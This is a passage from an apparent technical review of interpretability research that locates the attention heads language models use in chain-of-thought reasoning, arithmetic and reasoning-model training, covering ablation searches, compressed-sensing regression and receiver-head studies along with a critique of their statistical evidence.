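These results show that the main decision heads don't depend on arrows and function names. The heads are also much more stable than the sets in Qwen2.5-0.5B, which changed from one word problem to the next. This is partly because Nguyen and colleagues average each head's score over many problems. But all three formats list the known premises, name the chosen ones in brackets, cite a numbered rule and state the conclusion, in that order. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't show that the heads would stay the same in arbitrary formats.

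Free-form reasoning may use these heads differently. In an ordinary CoT, a model rarely cites a rule by number. Llama-2 7B, for example, restated that lempuses are tumpuses before concluding that Max is a tumpus. This requires retrieving the rule's content, whereas the symbolic format requires its label. A head that connects a premise with a rule number might therefore contribute little when the rules aren't numbered. The decision to stop also changes, because the model can introduce a second premise in a separate sentence. A fairer test would let the model choose its own wording and then locate the decisions in the text it produced.

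### Adjusting attention instead of removing heads

The same team also tried to improve reasoning under this prompting method by changing where heads attend. In January 2026, *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention* sorted heads by the patterns in their attention maps. Anchor heads attend mostly from a token to itself. Copy heads attend from each word of a repeated phrase to the corresponding word in the original. Aggregation heads spread information from one important word to many later ones.

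The main version of the method selects anchor and copy heads, which make up 7 to 20 per cent of the total. It strengthens their attention from a label such as "Rule14" to the text of that rule, and can also block attention from the label to other rules. The team applied these changes only while the model processed the prompt. Within the prompt, each label in the new problem comes before the text of its rule, and a transformer can't attend to later tokens, so the strengthening can affect only the solved examples.

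The gains were modest. On ProofWriter, accuracy rose from 79.67 to 82.50 per cent in Qwen3-32B, a net gain of 17 problems out of 600, and from 65.00 to 67.50 per cent in OLMo-2 32B. Phi-4 stayed at 76.33 per cent on ProofWriter and dropped slightly on PrOntoQA, from 99.40 to 99.00 per cent. In the two 32-billion-parameter models, applying the same adjustment to every head also raised accuracy, so the gains are weak evidence that the selected heads play a special role in logical reasoning.

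## Five heads and mathematics in six models: reasoning or arithmetic?

Nguyen and colleagues destroyed Llama-3.1-8B's deductions by removing about 3 per cent of its heads. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) removed only five heads from the same model, or 0.5 per cent, and roughly halved its accuracy on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. They found losses of roughly similar size in five other Llama and Qwen models. But the two heads that matter most in Llama-3.1-8B fetch the numbers in a sum. The experiment may therefore have located the arithmetic inside a CoT rather than the process that determines what to work out next.

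### Searching with random groups of heads

The simplest search removes each head in turn and measures the model's accuracy, which takes 1,024 evaluations in Llama-3.1-8B. A greedy search, which removes the worst head and then tests all the others again, takes 5,120 evaluations to choose five. Bair and colleagues needed only 100 because they removed many heads at a time:

1. Choose a random group of heads and set their outputs to zero.
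2. Record the model's accuracy on 100 GSM8K problems.
3. Repeat with other groups, arranged so that every head is missing from about the same number of runs.
4. Fit a regression that estimates how each head's removal changes accuracy, and take the five heads with the most harmful estimates.

For Llama-3.1-8B, Bair and colleagues used 100 groups of about 20 heads, so each head was missing from only about two runs. Ordinary regression can't estimate 1,024 separate effects from 100 measurements, so they assumed that only a few heads matter much to the task (sparsity) and that removing several heads has about the same effect as the sum of the effects of removing each one alone (additivity). If both assumptions hold, results from compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, suggest that the number of runs needed grows roughly with $k \log(N/k)$, where $k$ of the $N$ heads matter.

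The regression is a Lasso, which favours solutions with few non-zero effects:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x}\; \frac{1}{2M}\,\lVert y - (\beta_0 + \Phi x)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert x\rVert_1$$

Here $y$ lists the accuracies from the $M$ runs, and $\beta_0$ is the regression's estimate of the accuracy with no heads removed. $\Phi$ is a table with a 1 wherever a run removed a head and a 0 elsewhere, and $x$ lists the effect of removing each head. The first term penalises a poor fit to the measurements. The second adds up the absolute values of the effects, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that sum.

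Suppose a model has six heads, A to F, and scores 80 per cent. Removing C costs 30 points, removing E costs 10, and the others don't matter. An experimenter who knows only the score of the intact model makes four runs, each without three of the heads:

| Run | Heads removed | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | 50 | 30 |
| 2 | A, D, E | 70 | 10 |
| 3 | B, D, F | 80 | 0 |
| 4 | C, E, F | 40 | 40 |

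More than one explanation fits these figures exactly. For example, removing A, C and F could lower the score by 10, 30 and 10 points respectively, while removing B raises it by 10. The sizes of those effects add up to 60, compared with 40 in the true explanation. No other exact fit has a total as small as 40, so a Lasso with a light penalty selects C and E.

Backup heads violate the additivity assumption. If E and F could each replace the other, removing either one alone would do no harm, and only run 4, which removes both, would show a loss. The regression has no term for pairs, so it would have to attribute that loss to individual heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, the more basic problem is that a given pair of heads has only about a 4 per cent chance of being removed together in at least one of the 100 runs, so the search will usually fail to find heads that can replace each other.

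*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) presents a search method that does estimate joint effects. In Llama-3.1-8B, on history questions, they found that joint effects, especially between heads in the same layer, account for a larger share of the heads' influence in deeper layers. Pruning heads with these effects taken into account preserved more accuracy than pruning with a Lasso.

Bair and colleagues compared the two methods on GSM8K. Removing the five heads that ProxySPEX chose after 500 evaluations lowered the score by 41.9 points, and removing the five that Bair's own method chose after 300 lowered it by 41.1. But they ran ProxySPEX on a tenth of its original budget and only on layers 14 to 16, which contain the two strongest heads. The comparison shows that a Lasso is good enough to find heads with large separate effects, but it doesn't test whether the effects of heads add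 up in general.

### Losses on GSM8K and on general benchmarks

The table shows GSM8K accuracy before removal and the average drop afterwards, with its standard deviation over three random seeds. The general benchmarks are HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions), ARC-Challenge (school science) and MMLU.

| Model | Total heads | GSM8K before (%) | GSM8K loss (points) | Loss as a share of the original score | General loss (points) |
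|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 32.9 | 22.8 ± 6.9 | 69% | 1.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 672 | 65.7 | 40.8 ± 6.5 | 62% | 1.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 78.5 | 40.6 ± 6.8 | 52% | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 576 | 63.5 | 31.7 ± 9.2 | 50% | 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 784 | 82.6 | 60.5 ± 4.4 | 73% | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1,920 | 45.8 | 23.3 ± 4.7 | 51% | 0.2 |

Bair and colleagues list 512 heads for Qwen2.5-3B, but the Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives 36 layers of 16 heads, or 576 in total. The figure of 576 must be right, since Bair and colleagues' own results for this model include heads in layers 32 and 33.

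Removing five random heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its GSM8K score by 6.0 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5.8, and had almost no effect on direct arithmetic. Mean-ablating the selected heads instead of zeroing them still lowered the GSM8K score by 36.3 points. The selected heads are clearly more important to GSM8K than most heads, and the abnormal state that zeroing creates can't explain much of the loss.

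The general benchmarks are less useful for judging whether the heads serve reasoning. All four only require the model to rate given answers, without writing any steps. The small losses show that the model still understands text and remembers facts, but not whether it could still carry out, say, a long deduction.

### Whether larger models localise more strongly

The GSM8K results don't support Bair and colleagues' conclusion that larger models depend more heavily on a few heads, perhaps because they have room for more specialised ones. Qwen2.5-14B lost fewer points than either of the smaller Qwen models. Among the Llama models, the 3B and 8B versions lost nearly the same number of points, and larger models lost a smaller share of their original score.

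They ran the same search for writing code, producing swear words and finding rhymes, and the trend is no clearer there. With GSM8K, this makes four tasks, each tested on three Llama models and three Qwen models. The loss rises steadily with model size in only two of the eight combinations of task and model family, code in Llama and rhyming in Qwen, and it falls steadily for rhyming in Llama.

Two points favour the claim. Five heads make up about 1 per cent of the heads in Llama-3.2-1B but only 0.3 per cent of those in Qwen2.5-14B, so an equal loss in the larger model would come from removing a smaller part of it. The 14B result may also be unreliable, because the model scored only 45.8 per cent with no heads removed, well below the 3B version. The prompt or the scoring may have suited it badly. With three sizes per family, and the result for one of them in doubt, the effect of scale remains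 open.

### Two heads that fetch numbers

In Llama-3.1-8B, removing only L16H21 and L15H13 lowered the GSM8K score by 35 points, most of the average loss from removing five heads. Both heads were already known from work on bare arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-3-8B, the model's previous version, prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and patched one component at a time. They found that at the equals sign L16H21 attends to the first number, L15H13 to the second and L2H2 to the operator. Blocking the positions of those three tokens from receiving information from earlier positions did no harm, so each head needs to copy only information about the token it attends to.

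These heads resemble F and S in the toy network for "5 + 6 =", which fetch the two numbers for an MLP block to add. The model kept at least 96 per cent of its performance on addition, subtraction and division when everything except six heads and all the MLP blocks was mean-ablated. Multiplication needed 20 heads to reach 90 per cent.

In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) found the same two heads in Llama-3-8B with a different method. They used sums of three numbers and restricted how tokens could exchange information. In layers 0 to 14, they replaced each token's activity with its average over other sums that had the same token in the same place, which removed all information about the other numbers. After that, only the last token could attend to the others, and only in layers 15 and 16.

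The model still correctly answered 99.5 per cent of the additions it had originally got right. Mamidanna and colleagues then removed heads from the two open layers, starting with the least important. Accuracy was still 95.5 per cent when only 5 of the 64 heads remained. Of these, L16H21 attended to the first number, L15H13 to the second and L15H3 to the third.

Other work suggests that such heads are common. *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation* (2024) describes heads that attend to numbers and others that attend to operators, including words such as "plus". *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) splits attention in Llama-3.1-8B itself into finer units and identifies a group that fetches numbers in simple sums.

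Bair and colleagues also tested the heads on Arithmetic, a set of direct calculations without written steps. In Llama-3.1-8B, they chose heads with one dataset and measured the damage on both:

| Heads chosen using | Loss on GSM8K (points) | Loss on Arithmetic (points) | General loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 40.6 | 60.2 | 1.0 |
| Arithmetic | 37.2 | 67.2 | 0.2 |

The heads chosen using Arithmetic damaged performance on GSM8K almost as much as those chosen using GSM8K, although the Arithmetic search involved no CoT. The heads chosen using GSM8K damaged direct arithmetic more than they damaged GSM8K. Bair and colleagues infer from this that both datasets draw on the same mathematical mechanisms, and they call the capability mathematical reasoning. It is simpler to describe the heads as serving calculation, with or without a CoT. The bare-equation test on Qwen2.5-0.5B raised the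 same doubt about the heads found in that model.

### Calculation inside a chain of steps

Damage to calculation could easily account for the whole GSM8K loss in Llama-3.1-8B. After the removal, the model solved 37.8 per cent of the problems, about 48 per cent of its original score. Suppose a typical problem needs four calculations and that errors are independent. The proportion of calculations that still come out right would have to be

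$$0.48^{1/4} \approx 0.83$$

A model that chose every step correctly but got one calculation in six wrong would therefore lose as much as this one did. The model's accuracy fell much further on the Arithmetic dataset, from 85.3 to 25.1 per cent. The final scores therefore give no reason to think its choice of steps was damaged, though they don't prove that it survived. A direct check would be to read the failed answers and see whether the first error in each is a wrong calculation or a wrong choice of step, but Bair and colleagues don't report one.

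There is better evidence that retrieving numbers is separate from deciding what to do with them. Mamidanna and colleagues tested their restricted version of Llama-3-8B on two-number problems worded in different ways. On "The sum of A and B is", with numbers in place of the letters, it kept all the full model's correct answers. On a word problem about how many cookies John and Jane have in total, it kept 0.5 per cent of them, although the full model got 99.8 per cent right. The heads in layers 15 and 16 could still access the numbers, but the restriction had blocked information from passing between words in earlier layers, and the model apparently needs that information to recognise the problem as addition.

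Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, found a matching order of events when Llama-3-8B answers short word problems directly. They patched the outputs of whole layers between problems that differed in either the operation or the numbers. Information about the operation reaches the last token around layers 13 and 14, the numbers follow in layers 15 and 16, and the calculation begins at layer 18. L15H13 and L16H21 are in the layers that move the numbers, after the model has begun to represent which operation to use. These heads may do other jobs elsewhere in a CoT, such as helping the model copy numbers from the question, but none of these experiments tested that.

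Calculation still matters to CoT. Cheng and colleagues also measured how much CoT helps with different parts of GSM8K, using one Llama and three Qwen models. On average, it raised final-answer accuracy by 62.8 points. The gain was 58.7 points when the models received the right expression and only had to evaluate it, 17.6 points when they had to write the expression without evaluating it, and 6.7 points when they wrote expressions with letters in place of the numbers. On these problems, CoT mainly lets a model calculate in stages, so heads that supply numbers to each stage are part of what makes it useful.

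The versions with letters could also help separate the two explanations. If Llama-3.1-8B could still write the correct expression in letters without its five heads, the heads would be used to calculate with numbers. Otherwise, they would have some role in setting up the problem.

Arithmetic doesn't explain the result in one of the six models, Llama-3.2-1B. Removing its five GSM8K heads cut accuracy on GSM8K from 32.9 to 10.1 per cent, but on the Arithmetic dataset only from 51.7 to 49.7 per cent. None of these heads was among those chosen using Arithmetic. They therefore do something other than basic calculation. They could help the model choose steps, but they could equally help it process the question or finish the answer in the right form. The first head listed, L15H30, is in the last layer, where no later head can use its output.

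Bair and colleagues report no Arithmetic results for the Qwen models. The operand heads may not carry over to Qwen, because it splits numbers into single digits while Llama-3 treats a number such as 226 as one token. Four of the five heads they list for Qwen2.5-7B, which had the largest loss of all, are in the first two layers. One of them, L0H25, is also among the five listed for rhyming. Heads this early seem more likely to prepare text for later processing than to choose a step in a solution, though nobody has examined what these particular heads do.

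### Universal heads and heads for a question format

The search found more damaging heads than these five. Bair and colleagues first set aside universal heads, which kept appearing for unrelated tasks. They found these in every Llama model and in the two larger Qwen models, always in the first two layers. The losses below, in percentage points, come from removing one head at a time from Llama-3.1-8B. Mathematics is the average of GSM8K and Arithmetic, and code is the average of two programming benchmarks.

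| Head | Mathematics | Code | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0H31 | 5.8 | 47.0 | 13.2 |
| L1H29 | 81.3 | 63.4 | 37.9 |
| L1H31 | 81.2 | 40.9 | 25.8 |

Without L1H29, the model solved about 1 per cent of GSM8K problems. It often repeated a sentence from its own reasoning, and on one programming benchmark it answered every question with the same prime-testing function. This looks like a general breakdown in text generation. L0H31 attends almost entirely to the marker at the start of the text. Many heads attend there when they have no information to retrieve, and Bair and colleagues suggest that L0H31 may help to create this pattern.

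L1H29 would rank far above L16H21 on the measure used to identify mathematics heads, the size of the fall in GSM8K accuracy. Only the results on other tasks show that L1H29 isn't specific to mathematics. The choice of comparison tasks therefore determines which heads count as specialised, and a head that supported all written reasoning but no multiple-choice answering could be mistaken for a mathematics head.

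The smaller Llama models show how a head that handles a question format can be mistaken for one that handles a skill. Bair and colleagues used multiple-choice tests to search for heads responsible for hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In Llama-3.2-1B, the search returned L0H22 for all three subjects. Removing it reduced all three scores to about 25 per cent, the level of guessing, but it did the same to the score on MMLU, which tests general knowledge in a similar format. Scores on GSM8K and most other tasks hardly changed. Bair and colleagues conclude that the head handles this type of question and not any of the subjects.

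### What the five heads can do alone, and how stable the lists are

Bair and colleagues describe the task heads as necessary but not sufficient. In preliminary experiments, for which they give no figures, the model performed poorly when they kept the heads for a task and removed most of the others. The set is therefore not self-contained, which is unsurprising because removing L1H29 alone ruins most tasks. They didn't patch the heads' outputs into a failing run, so it is unknown whether the five are restoring heads.

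Bair and colleagues also chose to stop at five heads, because removing more did little extra damage and because they think most tasks have fewer than five important heads. In one search on Llama-3.1-8B, removing the top-ranked head lowered the GSM8K score by 28.1 points. Removing the next three lowered it by another 11.5 in total, and removing the fifth lowered it by 8.8 more, so there was no clear point at which the losses stopped.

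To check the lists, they compared their search with removing each head in turn. On average, with 100 evaluations, the two methods agreed on half of the top two heads, a third of the top five and a fifth of the top ten. With 300 evaluations, agreement rose to two thirds, just over half and just over a quarter. This is well above chance in a model with 1,024 heads, but too low to treat any one list as the model's mathematics heads. The search also saves less computation than it first appears, because they recommend trying three numbers of groups with three group sizes, and running all nine combinations takes 1,800 evaluations, more than removing each head in turn.

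For GSM8K in Llama-3.1-8B, the paper lists the top five heads from four searches: the greedy search, removing every head once, and two versions of the regression. All four lists contain L16H21 and L15H13, and three contain L13H18. Eight other heads fill the remaining places, and only one of them appears twice.

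## Models trained to reason: heads that appear in training and heads that track key sentences

Most of the chains of thought in the experiments so far are short, and many follow a fixed layout. Reasoning models write much longer ones, often thousands of tokens, in which they plan, check results and abandon failed attempts. Some researchers have compared models before and after they are trained to reason, to see which heads they start to use. Others have looked for heads that attend to particular parts of the reasoning. Neither method shows by itself that a head helps the model reach the right answer, and removing these heads has often had small or inconsistent effects.

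### Comparing circuits before and after training

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, compared three kinds of training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce written solutions. Distillation does the same with solutions from a stronger model, in this case DeepSeek-R1. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several solutions to each problem, here 16, and each solution earns a reward $R_i$. Training makes a solution more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below, in proportion to its advantage:

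$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)}$$

If 4 of the 16 solutions are right and score 1, and the rest score 0, each right solution has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.

Park and colleagues ran SFT and GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which has 336 heads, and used DeepSeek's published distilled models. For each model they built a circuit, meaning the heads, MLP blocks and connections that most affect the output on a given task. Patching every connection separately would take too long, so they estimated the effects from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes inside the network. The score for a connection from component $u$ to component $v$ is

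$$s_{uv} = (a_u - a'_u) \cdot \bar{g}_v, \qquad \bar{g}_v = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} g_v\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)$$

Here $a_u$ and $a'_u$ are $u$'s outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts, and $g_v$ is the gradient of the model's predictions with respect to $v$'s input. $\bar{g}_v$ is the average of this gradient over $m$ evenly spaced points from the corrupted input $x'$ to the clean input $x$. A connection therefore scores highly if what it carries differs between the prompts and the model's predictions respond to that difference. Park and colleagues kept the highest-scoring connections as each model's circuit and called a head "emergent" if it was in the trained model's circuit but not in the original model's.

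The method used to find these circuits could pick out heads that continue a conversational style of working as easily as heads that help solve the problem, because the clean and corrupted prompts differed mainly in the first words of the solution. For a reasoning model, the clean prompt contained a problem followed by the opening of that model's own solution, such as "Okay, so I have this problem". The corrupted prompt contained an opening from the original model, such as "To determine the molecular". For the original model, the two were swapped.

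The table gives the number of emergent heads in circuits built from AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems. The original model's circuit contained 56 heads.

| Training | Emergent heads | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 32 | Mostly in early to middle layers |
| SFT | 34 | Mostly in middle to late layers, and most persist once they appear |
| GRPO on competition-style mathematics | 19 | Heads come and go during training |
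| GRPO on GSM8K | 20 | Heads come and go during training |

About two thirds of the original circuit's heads, and all its MLP blocks, remained after distillation. Park and colleagues conclude that distillation and SFT add new components to existing ones, while GRPO searches for a small set of useful heads and drops those that don't increase the reward. As evidence, they report that the number of new heads under GRPO rose and fell with the reward.

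Some of the turnover may be noise. A head enters the circuit when its score passes a cut-off, so a slight change in score can make it "emerge" or disappear. The instability that Méloux and colleagues found in circuits could produce such changes even in an unchanged model. Under SFT, the heads identified by the same method were mostly stable, so noise probably doesn't explain all the turnover. However, SFT used a learning rate 40 times higher than the main GRPO run, and if GRPO changed the weights less, noise would make up more of the apparent change. Building two circuits from the same checkpoint, with different sampled openings, would show how much turnover noise produces.

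Park and colleagues also measured each head's share of the total score before and after training, and the results broadly agreed with the circuits. However, the measure is relative, so a head whose share rises from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent gets the same value as one whose share rises from 1 to 3 per cent.

The team repeated the training on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Heads again accumulated under SFT and came and went under GRPO, but the SFT heads were in early to middle layers instead of middle to late ones. GRPO also activated many more heads than in Qwen after the first 500 steps, despite an even lower learning rate, so the learning rate can't be the only influence on the number of heads. Park and colleagues suggest that GRPO has to develop broader skills in Llama because it starts with weaker mathematics, but they describe this as a correlational observation. The replication supports the claim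 that the two methods differ in stability, but not that GRPO needs only a few heads.

### Removing the emergent heads

To test whether the heads matter, Park and colleagues zero-ablated about five to ten of them in the distilled models. For comparison, they removed heads found only in the original model's circuit, and heads from a circuit for TriviaQA, a general knowledge question set. The table gives percentage accuracy on AIME, GPQA (graduate-level science) and AMC (an easier mathematics competition). The last column converts the scores into problems solved, assuming 30 problems for each AIME, 198 for GPQA and 83 for AMC.

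| Model and heads removed | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC | Solved, of 341 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, none | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 | 109 |
| 1.5B, reasoning heads | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 | 96 |
| 1.5B, original-model heads | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 | 84 |
| 1.5B, TriviaQA heads | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| 7B, none | 40.0 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 | 163 |
| 7B, reasoning heads | 53.3 | 46.6 | 35.8 | 78.3 | 166 |
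| 7B, original-model heads | 53.3 | 43.3 | 37.3 | 83.1 | 172 |
| 7B, TriviaQA heads | 50.0 | 50.0 | 34.3 | 79.5 | 164 |

Park and colleagues cite the fall from 30.0 to 26.6 per cent on AIME 2024 as evidence that the emergent heads matter, but this is a difference of one problem in thirty. The 7B model's rise from 40.0 to 53.3 per cent is a difference of four problems. Even if no other results changed, the probability of all four changing in the same direction by chance would be 1 in 8. The team describes averaging over several responses per problem, but every score in the table corresponds to a whole number of problems, as if the model had attempted each one once. The models also sampled their answers with some randomness, so rerunning the intact model could produce changes of this size.

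In the 1.5B model, removing the reasoning heads reduced the total number of solved problems by 13, while removing the original model's heads reduced it by 25. Removing the reasoning heads did more damage only on the two AIME sets. In the 7B model, removing any of the three groups left the total about the same or slightly higher. Park and colleagues suggest that some heads interfere with solving problems, so removing them can help. These few heads may also matter so little in the larger model that the differences in scores mostly reflect chance. Either way, a head's place in the circuit didn't predict whether removing it would hurt performance.

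In the 1.5B model, the TriviaQA heads may include a universal head, one that most tasks need, like L1H29 in Llama-3.1-8B. Park and colleagues don't report results for randomly chosen heads in these comparisons, so we can't tell how unusual a given loss is.

They acknowledge that zero-ablation is an aggressive test and explain why they didn't use mean-ablation. In a pilot on the 1.5B distilled model, mean-ablating five reasoning heads reduced the AMC score from about 60 to about 50, and mean-ablating five original-model heads reduced it by about the same amount. They took this as a sign that mean-ablation could not distinguish the two groups, partly because a suitable average is hard to compute over long and varied solutions. That difficulty is real, but equally important groups would also produce this result.

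Removing SFT heads had a much larger effect. Without five to ten of them, the model scored almost zero on AIME 2024, AMC and MATH, another set of competition problems. The results table lists the model as Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and gives its original scores as the baseline. If Park and colleagues removed the heads from that original model, the model already depended on them before the training that supposedly brought them into use.

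They also changed the strength of heads that emerged during GRPO on GSM8K:

| Change to the heads' outputs | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3 | 38.5 | 56.0 |
| Halved | 3.3 | 42.1 | 63.0 |
| Increased by 30 per cent | 3.3 | 30.1 | 60.2 |

Halving the heads lowered the AIME score and raised the MATH score, and so did strengthening them. If the heads supplied something that AIME problems need and MATH problems don't, the two changes should have had opposite effects. Only the AMC results fit that pattern.

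Park and colleagues also read the solutions and found that training improved planning but also introduced new kinds of error. In one problem, the goal is to find the largest possible real part of an expression involving a complex number. The original model correctly answered 540. The SFT model also derived 540, but then went wrong while checking its work. The GRPO model made a sign error early on. These examples show that longer reasoning can hurt as well as help, but they don't connect either mistake to a particular head.

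### Heads with thinking switched on and off

Some models can either write a long chain of thought or skip it, depending on the prompt. Park and colleagues compared circuits for the two modes in Qwen3-8B. They found many heads active only with thinking off, but none active only with thinking on. They infer that the thinking mode uses an efficient subset of the model's heads, and that the other mode uses extra heads to compensate.

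They then ablated some of the extra heads with thinking off. The score rose from 30.0 to 36.6 per cent on AIME 2024 and from 13.3 to 20.0 on AIME 2025, a gain of two problems each. It also rose on GPQA, from 44.9 to 49.4, but fell on AMC, from 67.4 to 61.4. With thinking on, the model scored 80.0 and 73.3 per cent on the two AIME sets, so removing the heads closed very little of the gap between the two modes. When the team allowed up to 64 attempts per problem on AIME 2024, the intact model did slightly better than the ablated one. The team suggests that the extra heads add noise to a single attempt but help the model explore different solutions over many attempts.

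However, the model still writes out reasoning when thinking is turned off. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) reports that Qwen3-8B's outputs on AIME 2024 were about 40 per cent as long with thinking off as with it on. It classified 98 per cent of the outputs with thinking off as containing implicit reasoning. Park and colleagues were therefore comparing two styles of written reasoning, which may be why the circuits overlapped so much.

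The difference between modes is clearer when the model really does answer at once. In their record-counting task, Shan and colleagues supplied the word "Total:" and had the model continue with a number. They looked for heads that attended to many records at that moment, using the score

$$B_h = M_h \cdot \frac{\exp(H_h)}{N}$$

$M_h$ is the share of head $h$'s attention that goes to records, $\exp(H_h)$ is the effective number of records it attends to, and $N$ is the number of records in the text. A head that spreads 60 per cent of its attention evenly over ten records scores 0.6, while one that puts the same share on a single record scores 0.06.

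Ablating the top 32 heads in Qwen3-8B at the answer position changed the count by an average of 54.5 per cent of the true number, compared with 4.0 per cent for random heads from the same layers. In Gemma-4-E4B, the figures were 24.7 per cent for the top 6 heads and 6.0 per cent for random ones. With thinking on, the heads that mattered were those that attended only to the next record. Shan and colleagues selected the two groups with separate scores, so some heads may belong to both. Still, both groups passed an ablation test with matched controls, and Park and colleagues' thinking-mode comparison has no such test.

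Shan and colleagues also tested whether training on written steps is enough to produce this difference. They trained two small transformers from scratch, each with four layers of eight heads, to count chosen letters in shuffled passages of Shakespeare. Only one saw training sequences that listed the letters before giving the total. That model reached 95 per cent accuracy and developed heads in its last layer that found the next letter. The other stayed at 21 per cent and developed heads in its first layer that attended to many letters at once. In this simple setting, the text of the training examples determined which kind of head appeared, without any reinforcement learning.

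### Measuring which sentences matter

Unlike counting, where the next step is obvious, solving a mathematics problem can take many routes. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, first measured which sentences in a chain of thought change its outcome, then looked for heads that attend to them. Their main model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which has 1,920 heads. They chose ten MATH problems that the model solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each, with an average length of 144 sentences.

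To measure a sentence's importance, they had the model continue 100 times from just after it, and 100 times from just before it so that the model could write something else. They then compared the final answers. If the model writes much the same sentence again, the comparison says little about whether the sentence matters, so they kept only the continuations in which the replacement had a different meaning:

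$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

Here $p(A)$ is the distribution of final answers when sentence $S_i$ stays, and $p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)$ is the distribution when a different sentence $T_i$ replaces it. A sentence is important if changing it leads to different answers.

In one problem, the model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first counts four bits for each of the five digits and gets 20. This is wrong because 6 is 110 in binary, so the first digit needs only three bits. The model then suggests converting the number to decimal as a check, which eventually leads it to the right answer, 19. That suggestion had the highest importance of any sentence in the solution. Making the model answer immediately after it would not reveal that importance, because the model hasn't yet done the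 conversion.

Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt influenced the final answer more than those that recalled facts or performed calculations. This fits the idea that once the model has chosen a method, it will usually do the calculations that follow from it. Bogdan and colleagues found the same pattern in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

### Finding receiver heads and removing them

Bogdan and colleagues expected later sentences to attend more to the important ones. For each head, they calculated the average attention that each sentence received from later sentences, leaving out those fewer than four sentences away. They then measured how uneven this attention was, using kurtosis:

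$$K = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^4}{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2\right)^2}$$

Here $x_i$ is the attention that sentence $i$ receives and $n$ is the number of sentences. If one of ten sentences receives all the attention, $K$ is about 8.1. If five of the ten share it equally, $K$ is 1. Heads with high values are "receiver heads". Kurtosis depends only on how the attention is distributed, so a head that gives very little attention to earlier sentences can still score highly if all of it goes to one of them.

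The heads were fairly consistent across problems, with a correlation of 0.67 between their kurtosis on one half of the problems and on the other. The top 16 also tended to favour the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.45 for random heads. They attended most to sentences that made plans, expressed doubt or checked earlier work. But checking sentences had relatively little influence on the final answer, so attention and importance don't always match. Across all sentences, attention from receiver heads correlated at only 0.22 with measured influence on later sentences.

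A sentence's position in the text also affects its score. A later sentence competes for attention with more preceding sentences, but is closer to the sentences that follow it. Bogdan and colleagues found no sign that these effects invalidated their results, but did little to correct for them beyond ignoring nearby sentences.

*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) applied the same method to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and found that many of the sentences the method selected were again about planning or self-reflection. This is evidence for the attention pattern in a third model. It doesn't separately test whether those sentences are important, because the method selected them by the attention they received.

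Training a model to reason may make receiver heads focus more on a few sentences, but the evidence is mixed. Bogdan and colleagues gave the same solutions to the original Qwen-14B and its reasoning version, and found that the top sentences received 1.8 times as much attention from receiver heads in the reasoning version. They found no such difference with the Llama model.

To test whether receiver heads affect accuracy, the team ablated them in the Qwen-14B reasoning model and, for comparison, ablated other heads from the same layers. They ran each of 32 problems 16 times. Without ablation, accuracy was 64.1 per cent.

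| Heads removed | Accuracy without receiver heads (95% interval) | Accuracy without other heads (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 (13% of all heads) | 48.8 (39.3–58.3) | 52.7 (43.0–62.5) |
| 512 (27% of all heads) | 27.7 (17.2–38.2) | 37.3 (27.5–47.1) |

Removing 128 heads of either kind made no significant difference. With 512 removed, the gap between the groups was significant in a problem-by-problem comparison (p = 0.02). Receiver heads therefore matter somewhat more than the other heads. But removing the other heads caused about three quarters as much damage, so most of the loss comes from removing a quarter of the model's heads, whichever they are. In a few late layers, more than half of the heads counted as receivers, so the two groups had to share some heads, which may have narrowed the gap.

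This is very different from Bair and colleagues' result, in which removing five heads halved accuracy on school mathematics. Bogdan and colleagues suggest that a long chain of thought gives a model many chances to correct errors or make up for missing heads. They also chose heads by their attention, while Bair and colleagues searched directly for the heads whose removal did the most damage.

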